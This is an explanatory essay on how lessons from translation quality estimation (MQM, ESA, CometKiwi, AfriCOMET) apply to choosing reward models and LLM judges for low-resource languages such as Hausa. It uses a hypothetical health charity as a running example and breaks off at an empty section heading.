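# Judging Model Outputs in Low-Resource Languages: Lessons from Translation Quality Estimation

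## Translation quality estimation, reward models and low-resource languages

Translation quality estimation (QE) predicts how good a translation is from the source text and the translation, without a reference translation. Similarly, a reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers that people like better. Developers train language models to raise that number, or use it to choose between candidate answers. QE systems and reward models are both scorers, meaning automatic systems that grade an output. An LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted for a grade, is also a scorer.

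Translation researchers have long studied how far such grades can be trusted. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou et al., 2025) dates the yearly comparison of automatic translation scores with human ratings at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) to 2007. Recent rounds include languages with very little digital text. Reward models are newer, and there is much less evidence on how they behave outside the major languages. Some of the translation evidence should carry over to them, but how much depends on what the two kinds of scorer have in common.

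### Scoring a translation without a reference

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, illustrate the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), translated as "I don't speak Spanish!", which should score 25 out of 100. The English is faultless, so neither a person who knew no Italian nor a system that looked only at the English would have a reason to mark it down. The translation loses points because, compared with the Italian, it has the wrong speaker and the wrong language and adds an exclamation mark.

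Translation researchers separate adequacy (whether a translation keeps the meaning) from fluency (whether it reads well). The example is fluent but inadequate, which is dangerous for a reader who cannot check the source.

A QE system learns from human ratings how to score a translation, and most of those ratings come from three protocols. In direct assessment, the rater reads the source and the translation and gives a single score from 0 to 100. This is quick, and any bilingual person can do it, but scores vary a lot between raters. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) note in *Error Span Annotation* that the scores also favour fluency at the expense of adequacy.

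Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) asks for much more. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation, describes it as a hierarchy of translation errors that users can adapt to their purpose. Trained annotators mark every faulty stretch of text, name the type of error and call it minor or major. The score then follows from a formula:

MQM score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

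Some users deduct less for trivial errors, and *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) deducts only 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. Under that weighting, an annotator who marked "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error would give a score of −10.1. A perfect score is zero and there is no minimum, so longer texts tend to score worse. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a passage with two major errors scores −10, and the same passage repeated twice scores −20, although the quality is the same.

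In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters still mark errors as minor or major but do not name their types. They then score the translation from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. The WMT 2025 guidance labelled 0 "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". In one example from Kocmi and colleagues, a rater gave 17 to a German translation that turned chard into lard and collards into cabbages.

To test the protocol, the researchers re-rated 12 English–German translation systems and one human translation, then compared the resulting ranking with one from existing high-quality MQM ratings. ESA ordered 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs the same way, the same share as a new round of MQM ratings. Although this result comes from one well-resourced language pair, ESA may be most useful for less-resourced languages, because an MQM rating can cost up to ten times as much as a direct assessment, and trained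 MQM annotators are hard or impossible to find for many smaller languages.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to ESA. Raters see several translations of the same source side by side and score them in steps of five, with a written description for each band of the scale. Professional English-to-Japanese translators needed 54 seconds per segment when they saw three translations at once, compared with 78 seconds when they saw one. WMT (2026) adopted the new protocol for its human ratings. On its scale, a score of 25 is at the bottom of the "borderline" band, which is for translations that convey part of the meaning and need a major rewrite.

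### How CometKiwi arrives at a score

CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) entered in that year's WMT contest, is a good system to learn from because it has few parts. It joins the translation and the source into one sequence and feeds it to a multilingual encoder, a neural network that other researchers had already trained on text in many languages. The encoder turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers (a vector) that depends on everything else in the sequence, so the vector for "Spanish" can reflect that "italiano" appears in the other text.

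An encoder has a stack of layers, each with its own set of vectors. CometKiwi takes a weighted sum over the layers and learns the weights in training, so that it can ignore layers that do not help. From the result it keeps a single vector, the one for a special marker at the start of the sequence, as a summary of the whole pair. A small two-layer network converts this vector into one number, the predicted score ŷ. If y is the human rating, training reduces the squared error:

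loss = ½ (y − ŷ)²

The models were trained by ordinary regression in two rounds. The first used 657,000 direct assessments in 24 language pairs, with reference translations as additional input. The second used ratings from QE data, with only sources and translations as input. The submitted system averaged six such models and came first among multilingual entries, and its scores had a correlation of 0.572 with human ratings.

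The recipe is not specific to any language, and CometKiwi will return a score for any two pieces of text. In a language without ratings, the score depends entirely on cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language of an ability learned from data in others. Users cannot tell from the score whether the transfer worked.

The 2022 model is also old. In *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) improved its correlation by up to ten points with a larger version, and newer systems have since overtaken both.

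### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A hypothetical health charity in northern Nigeria wants an assistant that answers parents' questions in Hausa. Its staff cannot read every answer, so they would like to use an existing reward model to catch the bad ones. They must first find out whether its scores reflect the quality of answers in Hausa. All numbers given for the charity are invented.

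A parent asks how to make a sugar-and-salt drink for a child with diarrhoea. Answer A gives the usual recipe, a litre of clean water with six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt. Answer B, in equally good Hausa, swaps the amounts of sugar and salt. This error is the counterpart of "I don't speak Spanish!", but it could harm a child who drinks the mixture.

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Its developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a layer that produces one number r for a prompt and an answer. The training data are comparisons: people saw two answers to the same prompt and chose one. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

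P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability that people prefer A is 73%. With equal scores it is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. Training lowers a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. For a difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so training changes the scores more after a wrong prediction than after a right one.

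Only the difference enters the formula. Add any constant c to the score of every answer to a prompt, and it cancels:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

With c = 10 the scores become 11.5 and 10.5, and the probability is still 73%. The constant can differ between prompts, since raters never compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. In practice one network scores all prompts, so the constants are unlikely to be random, but nothing in the loss makes them equal. A score of 1.5 for a Hausa answer can therefore show only that the answer is better than another one to the same question, not that it is good.

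CometKiwi, by contrast, is trained by regression on human ratings, which fix the scale of its scores. Adding 10 to all its predictions would sharply increase the squared error. The scale is still not perfectly consistent across languages, since *XQ-MEval* (2026) found that translation metrics, too, score some languages higher than others when translation quality is equal.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training on ratings. The user writes an instruction, adds the input and the output, and asks for a score or for the better of two outputs. Lavie and colleagues tested 12 language models as judges of translations this way, using one template and no worked examples. Others ask the model for more before it gives a score. In *Hy-MT3*, for example, the judge that Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) built for its translation models first lists each error with its type and severity, much as an MQM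 annotator would.

LLM judges are convenient for a language with no ratings to train on, but their results depend on details that should not matter. When Kreutzer and colleagues used LLM judges from 2024 to compare two models' answers, the win rates changed with the wording of the instruction, the order of the two answers and the choice of judge.

### Measuring agreement with people

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers move together, from −1 (in opposite directions) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (in the same direction). Pearson correlation measures how nearly the paired values lie on a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the higher score to the item that people prefer.

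Suppose the charity's nurses rate three answers to the same question at 90, 60 and 20, and the reward model gives them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The model has swapped the top two answers. Pearson correlation is still 0.85, because the model scored the worst answer far below the other two. Spearman correlation is 0.5, and pairwise accuracy is two out of three. The same mistake can look mild or serious depending on the measure, so readers need to know which measure a study reports to interpret its headline figure.

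There is also no fixed accuracy that counts as a good result. On closely matched translations between Chinese and English, *Hy-MT3* reports that ten professional annotators agreed with an expert-revised standard on 54.7% of pairs on average, and that the team's LLM judge reached 59.9%. The judge's score is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but it was higher than most of the annotators' scores on those pairs.

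A scorer can work at segment level or at system level. At segment level it judges single outputs, such as a sentence, a paragraph or an answer. At system level it ranks whole systems by their average scores, so random errors on single outputs largely cancel. The charity needs agreement at system level to choose between two assistants, but it needs agreement at segment level to hold back the recipe with six spoonfuls of salt. Segment-level agreement is harder to achieve, and several LLM judges at WMT25 did well at system level but badly at segment level.

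By 2026 CometKiwi was far behind the best judges at both segment and system level. In the WMT26 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, which cover eight translation directions, Gemini 3.6 Flash with a plain prompt scored 0.736 at segment level and 0.924 at system level. The 2022 CometKiwi scored 0.426 and 0.724, the lowest average of the systems listed. The segment score is a form of Pearson correlation and the system score is a form of pairwise accuracy, so the two are not comparable. One of the eight directions is English to Northern Sámi, but the averages do not show how either system did on it.

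### How far the analogy goes

A translation scorer and a reward model both learn to predict human judgements of an output given an input. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, trained a translation metric as a reward model. They used pairs of human-rated translations of the same source and trained the metric with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the better translation higher. They also added a margin equal to the difference in human ratings, which trains the metric to separate the scores more when the ratings are further apart.

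Tan and Monz train on preferences because ratings are noisy. Two raters often give the same translation quite different scores, and Tan and Monz argue that a model learns more reliably from which translation is better than from the scores themselves. The fairest comparison is with COMET-22, a metric trained by regression on the same encoder. On the WMT data from 2022, pairwise accuracy rose from 54.5% to 55.4% at segment level, which is a small gain, and from 82.8% to 85.8% at system level (their text gives the system-level gain as 2.6 points, their table as 3.0). Preferences look like a workable replacement for ratings here, perhaps a better one, but the training method matters less than the size of the model. Their version with nine billion parameters reached 58.9% at segment level and 91.2% at system level.

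The experiment also shows that scores can drift when nothing fixes their level. With the Bradley–Terry loss alone, ReMedy's scores rose during training until they averaged 17.18, whatever the input. Wider gaps between scores lower the loss, and the general level is free to move while the gaps grow. Tan and Monz instead say that raising all scores lowers the loss, but a constant added to every score cancels out and leaves the loss unchanged. A penalty on scores outside −3 to 3 brought the average down to 1.33 and raised mean accuracy from 65.9% to 72.9%.

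ReMedy's results on smaller languages are mixed. It did worse than the regression metrics on English–Hindi and English–Icelandic in the 2024 data, which Tan and Monz attribute to the underlying model's limited exposure to these languages. But it beat them on English–Livonian and Yakut–Russian, for which it had no training data, and Tan and Monz don't explain why.

*Déjà Vu* applies the practices of translation research to multilingual language models. In one experiment, the researchers translated 250 human-written prompts in five languages into another language and back, then had GPT-4o compare two models' answers. Round-trip translation shifted the difference in win rate by 0.02 to 0.14 on average, depending on the translator, and mostly in favour of the same model. Testing in Hausa with prompts translated from English could introduce a similar distortion. In another comparison, a handful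 of Hebrew prompts was enough to separate two models, while 300 Chinese prompts were not.

They also tested four LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 against users' choices between two chatbot answers in 18 languages other than English. The judges' agreement with users was low, between 0.20 and 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. No judge was best in every language. The votes may partly explain the low agreement, since between 27% and 43% of the comparisons in each language ended in a tie. All four judges were prompted language models, so extending the result to trained reward models is reasonable but still a guess.

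Kreutzer and colleagues themselves warn that some methods may not transfer, because open-ended tasks are more ambiguous than translation. A source sentence determines most of what a good translation says, so the many correct translations of "We do not speak Italian" all mean nearly the same thing. But one good answer to "How do I keep my baby healthy?" might discuss vaccines and another breastfeeding, and two raters can prefer different answers without either being wrong. Low agreement between a scorer and a rater is therefore weaker evidence that the scorer is wrong.

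Judging an answer can also require knowledge that the question doesn't supply. A scorer that reads both languages well enough can find a mistranslation by comparing the translation with its source. But nothing in the parent's question shows that six spoonfuls of salt is wrong. The scorer has to know that already and recognise the mistake in Hausa. Success at catching mistranslations is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will catch false medical advice.

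Translation quality estimation and reward models also differ in their human data. Translation has protocols for giving outputs absolute scores. Other tasks mostly rely on comparisons, which Zouhar and colleagues attribute to a lack of such protocols. Reward models are trained on which of two answers people preferred, so their training data may not show when both answers were bad.

The analogy with translation is stronger for narrower tasks. Kreutzer and colleagues observe that evaluation is moving towards tasks with well-defined answers, such as coding and mathematics, which resemble translation more. Health questions fall in between, because the sugar-and-salt recipe has a right answer almost as definite as a translation's, but general advice on raising a baby does not.

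### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few human ratings to train on, but studies have no agreed cut-off. *Déjà Vu* counts a language as low-resource if it has fewer than ten million native speakers, which includes Danish and Finnish. Hausa has tens of millions and would not qualify, though Danish has far more online text per speaker. *Hy-MT3* classes 64 languages as "lower-resource", in addition to a main set of 33, without stating a threshold. Tencent's largest model improved from 64 to 92 points out of 100 in a single generation on translation between these 64 languages and Chinese. However, those scores came from LLM judges, and the team checked the judges against human raters in too few languages to show whether they can be trusted in most of the 64.

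A language can also have plenty of text but few quality ratings. In 2022 Rei and colleagues had no official QE training data for five of their language pairs. Three involved Khmer, Pashto and Yoruba, but the other two were English into Japanese and English into Czech, and both Japanese and Czech have plenty of text. In their own tests, the finished system, CometKiwi, had a correlation with human ratings of 0.82 for Nepali into English and only 0.38 for English into Japanese. Such figures also depend on how much the translations differ in quality, so they do not prove that CometKiwi was better at judging Nepali. They do show that the amount of text in a language is a poor guide to how well a scorer will agree with human raters in that language.

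When vetting a scorer, it helps to count separately the text its base model saw, the ratings its developers trained it on, and the people who could supply new ratings. The charity does not know how much Hausa text its reward model's base model saw. It has found no Hausa comparisons in the published training data, but it employs nurses who speak Hausa and can rate answers.

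## Choosing a scorer trained mostly on other languages

If the charity's reward model can judge Hausa at all, it almost certainly learned to do so from other languages. The same is true of most scorers available for low-resource languages, so the choice depends largely on how well cross-lingual transfer works and where it fails.

### How transfer works

A scorer's base model learns from plain text in many languages, and the scoring head on top of it learns from ratings or comparisons, usually in far fewer languages. Developers normally adjust the base model while they train the head. XLM-R, the encoder in several of the systems below, learned by filling in hidden words in 2.5 terabytes of text from about a hundred languages. The text didn't mark which sentences were translations of each other, but one network handled every language, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar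 vectors whatever their language.

A head trained on English can then score Hausa. In a reward model the head is usually just a list of weights w, and the score is the weighted sum of the numbers in the answer's vector h:

score = w · h

Suppose the vectors held only two numbers and the weights were (3, 1). With invented vectors for the sugar-and-salt recipe, the scores might be:

| Answer | h | Score |
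|---|---|---|
| English, correct recipe | (0.9, 0.1) | 2.8 |
| English, amounts swapped | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| Hausa, correct recipe | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 |
| Hausa, amounts swapped | (0.4, 0.8) | 2.0 |

The second number depends on the language but not on the recipe, so it cancels when the model compares two Hausa answers. The first number separates correct recipes from incorrect ones, but less clearly in Hausa. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model gives the correct recipe an 89% chance of being preferred in English and a 65% chance in Hausa. Transfer has worked here, since the ranking is right, but a small error in the vectors could reverse the ranking.

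The vectors are worst for languages that were not in the base model's training data. A list of supported languages is only a partial guide, because a language can be listed even if the training data included very little text in it.

Spelling and script also affect how well a model handles a language. Encoders and language models break text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which their developers build from the training text. Common English words such as "salt" are usually one token, while the Hausa word for salt, "gishiri", may be split into several fragments that also occur in unrelated words. The model then has to learn the word's meaning from the combination of fragments, with fewer examples. The text also uses more tokens, and XLM-R accepts at most 512 at a time. An unfamiliar script makes these problems worse, because the text then shares almost no tokens with languages the model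 handles well. Most Hausa writing uses Latin letters, so this would mainly affect the charity if parents wrote in Ajami, the Arabic script for Hausa.

### Borrowing ratings from other languages

Translation researchers have measured how well ratings in one language can replace ratings in another. Ranasinghe, Orăsan and Mitkov (2020), in *TransQuest*, built a QE system on XLM-R and trained it on 21,000 rated translations into English from Estonian, Romanian and Russian. They then continued the training with small numbers of ratings for Nepali or Sinhala, which they class as low-resource. With 100 Nepali ratings, the system's Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.742. The same encoder reached 0.124 when trained on those 100 ratings alone and 0.791 when trained on 7,000 Nepali ratings alone.

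So most of the system's accuracy came from the borrowed ratings. XLM-R's training data already included some Nepali, but the model needed thousands of ratings from somewhere to learn to recognize a bad translation. However, Nepali was the source language, so every translation the system judged was in English. The charity instead needs a scorer that can find faults in Hausa text.

In *Ensemble-based Transfer Learning for Low-resource Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wu, Hsieh and Liu (2021) tested translations out of English and got much weaker results. They used German and Chinese as target languages, which are not low-resource, and simulated a shortage by training on only 100 ratings for each. The other training ratings, 7,000 per language pair, were for translations into English from Romanian, Estonian and Nepali. On the German and Chinese translations together, a single model had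 a correlation of 0.118, and an ensemble that combined the predictions of many models had a correlation of 0.298.

Even 0.298 may be too high, because the ensemble learned its weights on development data and the paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores come from development or test data. But the system used small recurrent networks instead of an encoder like XLM-R. The two language pairs are also hard, since TransQuest reached only 0.47 for German and 0.48 for Chinese with 7,000 ratings each. The experiment is best read as showing how poor transfer was without a strong multilingual base model.

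### How much depends on the base model

Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest evidence on Hausa in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*. They trained translation metrics on ratings from well-resourced languages, none of them African, and compared encoders. One was AfroXLM-R, a version of XLM-R further trained on text in 17 African languages.

For Hausa translations scored without a reference, changing the encoder from InfoXLM, which CometKiwi uses, to AfroXLM-R raised the Spearman correlation from 0.273 to 0.482 with the ratings unchanged. Training the model to score both with and without references raised it further, to 0.586. CometKiwi itself reached 0.245, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 0.284. XLM-R already covered Hausa before the extra training that produced AfroXLM-R, so covering the language was evidently not enough.

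AfriCOMET's headline result, an average Spearman correlation of 0.441, comes from the version that also uses a reference translation. The average covers 13 language pairs, one of them an English–French control, and 17 test sets, because English–Yoruba appears five times. For a team with no reference answers, the more relevant figure is the QE version's average of 0.389, compared with 0.274 for CometKiwi and 0.307 for GPT-4.

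Correlations for individual languages also varied widely around the average. The QE version reached 0.718 for Swahili but only 0.060 for Twi, which is missing from AfroXLM-R's training text. Luo and Kikuyu are missing too, yet they reached 0.174 and 0.317. Absence from pretraining therefore suggests that a scorer will do poorly, but doesn't guarantee it. A low correlation also doesn't always mean that transfer failed. IsiXhosa reached only 0.130, even though the encoder covers it. The likely reason is that the median isiXhosa translation had a human score of 100 out of 100, which left little difference in quality for a scorer to rank.

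### What African ratings added

Wang and colleagues also tried adding an existing set of African ratings to the training data, but the Spearman correlation went down. The set had only 99 source sentences and one rater per translation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried again with far more data in *SSA-COMET*. They had over 63,000 new ratings of news translations in 13 language pairs and used about 50,000 of them for training. Their encoder had been trained on text in 76 languages.

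This time the ratings helped. The table gives Spearman correlations for models that see a reference, with the same encoder and training method throughout.

| Ratings used in training | Hausa | Average of ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-African languages only | 0.476 | 0.538 |
| African languages only | 0.425 | 0.586 |
| Both | 0.502 | 0.626 |

On average, scorers trained on African ratings did better than those trained on ratings from elsewhere, and scorers trained on both did best. Hausa was an exception. A scorer trained on nearly 4,700 Hausa ratings and tens of thousands in other African languages judged Hausa worse than one trained only on non-African ratings. Noise may be part of the reason, since the correlation between the two Hausa raters was only 0.476. A team that collects its own ratings should combine them with existing ratings from other languages rather than train on its own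 alone.

Without reference translations, the new ratings raised the average from 0.474 to 0.579. Wolof gained the most, rising from 0.407 to 0.689, while Hausa rose from 0.388 to 0.428. The languages that gained the most were often those where transfer had worked poorly.

Li and colleagues also tested whether prompted language models beat trained metrics. Without references, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.603, SSA-COMET 0.579 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.569. Nearly all of Gemini's lead over SSA-COMET comes from Emakhuwa, a language spoken in Mozambique and not covered by SSA-COMET's encoder. Gemini scored 0.481 on it and SSA-COMET 0.237. Without Emakhuwa, the averages are 0.616 for Gemini and 0.617 for SSA-COMET. In Hausa, MetricX-24, a trained metric from Google, scored 0.436, slightly ahead of SSA-COMET (0.428) and Gemini (0.401).

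In 2025, trained metrics and LLMs were nearly tied wherever the encoder had been trained on the language, and the LLMs were much better where it hadn't. The LLMs in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably ahead in both cases. Trained metrics are still far cheaper to run, which matters to anyone scoring every answer an assistant gives.

Each LLM prompt also included five rated translations from the language pair being scored, chosen to span the range from worst to best. Results were significantly worse without them. Asking the models to mark errors before giving a score, as human raters do, made them less accurate, and Gemini's average with references fell from 0.625 to 0.590.

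### Reward models across languages

Results for reward models are more encouraging than those for translation, but they mostly come from higher-resource languages. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models in one language and used them to improve a language model's output in another. They tested summarization in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, all of which they describe as relatively high-resource.

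They used the scores for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Human judges preferred the improved output to the original in up to about 70% of cases. English was generally a good language to train the reward model in. A reward model trained in another language sometimes did better than one trained in the language of the output. They suggest this happens because a reward model picks up accidental preferences, such as for certain words, which a language model can exploit more easily when both work in the same language. The direct evidence for this is thin, since a simple word-count model predicted the scores only slightly better when a reward model was working in its own language (R² of 0.65 against 0.63).

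The same reward models were not very accurate as judges. On held-out human ratings, most beat a trivial baseline, such as always choosing the more common label, by a modest margin, and some of the dialogue models did worse than a rule based only on length. Human raters disagree a lot on these tasks, which limits any scorer's measured accuracy. The Vietnamese reward model was about as accurate as the trivial baseline in Vietnamese, yet it improved summaries in other languages. A weak scorer can raise average quality when it is used to choose among many candidates, but it would not be reliable enough to catch individual bad answers.

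Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, made a more direct comparison. They took 86,000 English comparisons, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version, using two small language models as bases. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of answers, translated into the same four languages, none of which is low-resource.

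The English-trained models did better overall in every language, by 3 to 4% on average in the paper's summary and by 2.6 to 6.0 points in individual comparisons. In Chinese, English training raised accuracy on reasoning by 26.7 points with one base model and 16.9 with the other, but much of the reasoning category is mathematics and program code, where the language of the answer matters less. It lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 14.0 and 11.1 points, which is the more worrying result for a health assistant.

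Hong and colleagues argue that English has an advantage because training on it disturbs the base model less. They gave the reward models the same passages in five languages and measured how far the vectors had collapsed towards a single direction. English-trained models stayed closest to the base model, and Korean-trained ones moved furthest from it. This fits the account of transfer above, because a shared space is useful only while it keeps different things apart. But all the non-English training data was machine-translated, and translation errors could have caused both the collapse and the lower accuracy. The experiment shows that original English data beat a machine translation of it. It didn't test whether English data would beat comparisons made by Korean speakers, which a team with Hausa-speaking raters would want to know.

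### Judges trained in several languages

M-Prometheus is a family of LLM judges that give written feedback along with a score or a choice. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained them on English, French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, and tested them on benchmarks that together cover 30 languages. Most of these languages are well-resourced. The benchmarks include some with much less text, such as Swahili, Basque and Telugu, but not Hausa.

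Their experiment with training data is useful to anyone thinking of translating English comparisons into Hausa. They trained one version of the judge on examples translated into three languages, and another on examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote directly in those languages. The directly written examples gave better results on every test except M-RewardBench, which is itself a translation of RewardBench. On MM-Eval, which consists mostly of text by native speakers, the judge trained on translations scored lower (62.8%) than one trained on English alone (64.6%). Adding directly written examples in three languages to the English data raised the score only slightly, to 64.8%, and adding them in five raised it modestly, to 66.2%.

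Changing the base model made a bigger difference. With the same English training data, a judge built on Mistral scored 54.3% accuracy on MM-Eval, and one built on Qwen2.5 scored 64.6%. EuroLLM and Aya Expanse, which were designed to be multilingual, did worse as base models than Qwen2.5. In AfriCOMET, by contrast, an African-centred encoder helped a lot. The results probably differ because Qwen2.5 had already been trained on plenty of text in most of the languages on the test. A specialised base model should help most in languages that the general one barely covers.

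Training on scored translations helped a scorer judge answers, mainly by making it better at spotting those that mix languages by mistake. When Pombal and colleagues added examples of scored translations to the training data, accuracy on MM-Eval rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, more than with any other addition they tried.

mR3 has the widest coverage. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, trained these judges, which reason in writing before they decide, on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The number of languages is misleading, though. In the six-class scale of language resources that they use, the top class supplied 61,150 of the examples and the bottom three classes supplied 33 between them. Most of the low-resource languages have one or two examples each, too few to teach a judge anything about them.

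In the main tests, judges compared two answers in the same 30 languages that M-Prometheus covered. The largest mR3 model was right 89.2% of the time on M-RewardBench and 86.1% on MM-Eval. But its base model, Qwen3-14B, had already scored 88.5% and 84.3% before this training. A judge built on the same base and trained only on English examples scored 88.1% and 84.0%, so multilingual training added about one to two points. The English judge was also trained on a different and much smaller set of examples, which makes even this small gap hard to interpret.

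Anugraha and colleagues also found that the judges were most accurate when both the instructions and the reasoning were in English, whatever the language of the answer. The judges were somewhat less accurate when they reasoned in the language of the answer, but native speakers could then check the reasoning. Native speakers rated mR3's reasoning 2.78 out of 3 for factual correctness, compared with 2.06 for the base model's. The charity's nurses might accept slightly worse verdicts if they can read the reasons for them.

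### From "transfer works" to "transfer works in Hausa"

None of the preference tests in these four studies includes Hausa, so applying their conclusions to it is extrapolation and calls for caution. ArmoRM-8B, an English-trained reward model from 2024 that Hong and colleagues tested, was right on 90.4% of RewardBench in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing in Chinese, one of the best-resourced languages. Errors in the translated test may account for some of the loss. Still, a reward model can transfer "strongly", as Hong and colleagues put it, while making about three times as many mistakes in Chinese as in English.

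In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu and colleagues looked for a property of a language that would predict how well transfer works, but didn't find one. Neither the amount of text in pretraining nor any of the grammatical and phonological features they tested explained which pairs of languages worked well together. Russian, the only language in the study with a non-Latin script, transferred rather badly to the others, but the researchers did not consider the pattern clear. With six languages, they could have detected only a very strong pattern.

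The translation studies tested Hausa, and their results show that a scorer's success in one African language is a poor guide to its success in another. CometKiwi's correlation with human ratings was 0.756 for Swahili and 0.245 for Hausa. Some of that gap probably comes from the test, because the Swahili translations were produced by a weaker system whose errors may have been easier to find. Within Hausa, the correlation also varied with the text. The first version of AfriCOMET, scoring with reference translations, reached 0.620 on Wikipedia sentences translated by one system and 0.479 on news sentences translated by several.

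Transfer to Hausa is therefore possible, and it can be quite good with the right base model. But we can't use this evidence to estimate how accurately a particular reward model judges health answers. Health answers differ more from translated news than news does from Wikipedia, and judging them takes knowledge of medicine as well as Hausa.

### Which scorers to shortlist

An English-trained reward model is the easiest starting point. English has the most human comparisons, and in both studies that tried it, using an English-trained model directly worked at least as well on average as training on a machine translation of the same data. I would be wary of any "Hausa" reward model trained on translated English.

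Checking the base model is as important as checking the comparisons. A team can have it translate a few dozen real questions into English and ask a speaker of the language to check the results, or compare how many tokens it needs for a Hausa text and for the English version. Passing either check doesn't show that the scorer works, but a bad result lets the team rule it out with little effort.

A multilingual scorer has a small advantage on average, and a larger one if its training data includes a useful amount of the target language. It helps to ask how many examples are in that language, since a dataset covering "72 languages" can have only one example in some of them. Multilingual judges may also be better at detecting when an answer drifts into another language, at least if their training included scored translations.

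Tuning a scorer on target-language ratings has worked best where transfer is weak, as with Wolof, but the gain in Hausa was small even with thousands of ratings. In TransQuest, 100 ratings were enough for Nepali, but that many may not be enough for scoring text in a low-resource language, because TransQuest was scoring English text. Tuning also uses ratings that a team needs for testing, and without a separate test set the team can't tell whether tuning helped.

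The charity's nurses have time to rate 300 answers (an invented figure), which is too few to rely on for training but enough for a first comparison of candidate scorers. The charity shortlists an English-trained reward model, a multilingual judge and a recent general-purpose LLM with five rated Hausa answers in its prompt. It keeps those five out of the test and will consider tuning only if all three do badly on the rest.

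## Collecting human ratings and measuring how far raters agree

The charity can only judge the three scorers on its shortlist against its nurses' ratings, and those ratings will contain errors. If two nurses often rate the same answer differently, even a perfect scorer's ratings will often differ from at least one nurse's. So the charity needs to know how closely its nurses agree before it blames a scorer for a poor result.

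### Recruiting raters

Standard written Hausa follows the dialect of Kano, and a rater from Kano may mark down a word that parents in Sokoto use every day. Raters should speak the variety the users speak, or at least agree beforehand on which varieties count as correct. Raters of health answers also need medical knowledge. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes human ratings in every language tested and a record of the raters' language skills, expertise and conflicts of interest. A nurse who helped build the assistant would have such a conflict.

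Finding enough raters can be the hardest step. Wang and colleagues planned to cover more languages in AfriMTE, the set of human ratings they used to test AfriCOMET, but had enough evaluators for only 13 language pairs. Ratings can also be hard to get for widely spoken languages. WMT (2026) dropped English–Korean from its evaluation task because the organisers could not obtain human ratings.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected 90,000 ratings of language models' answers in ten Indian languages. It paid native speakers 10 rupees per item, and each item took about five minutes. At that pace, 300 ratings would take the charity's nurses 25 hours.

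### Deciding what to ask

The wording of the task affects which errors show up in the ratings. For *MLQE-PE*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) had translators score translations from 0 to 100 and had others correct them. In one Chinese translation, a man in a cage enjoys rubbing a rusted pub instead of rusted bars. Correcting this takes one word, so the translation looks fairly good by number of edits, but it scored only 33. Swapped amounts of sugar and salt are just as easy to correct, so the charity should ask raters how good an answer is, not how much correction it needs.

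Wang and colleagues considered MQM for AfriMTE, but found during training that it was hard for non-experts to learn. Their simplified version has four types of adequacy error: additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text. Raters compare the translation with the source, mark the errors and give a score from 0 to 100, with written descriptions at 0, 34, 67 and 100. They rate fluency in a separate task, looking only at the translation. Separating the two tasks should make it harder for smooth wording to hide a wrong meaning.

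Protocols for open-ended answers are less settled. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, used separate 1-to-7 scales for instruction following, naturalness and coherence. The recipe with six spoonfuls of salt could get full marks on all three, because none covers whether the content is true. PARIKSHA's raters checked answers for hallucinations (invented or false content), but found this tricky and slow because they had to search online.

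Most of those raters found it easier to choose between two answers than to rate one. But when both answers contained hallucinations, the raters still chose one as better 53% of the time. The charity wants to hold back bad answers, so it asks its nurses to score each answer from 0 to 100 and to say separately whether it is medically safe to send.

### Training, control items and second ratings

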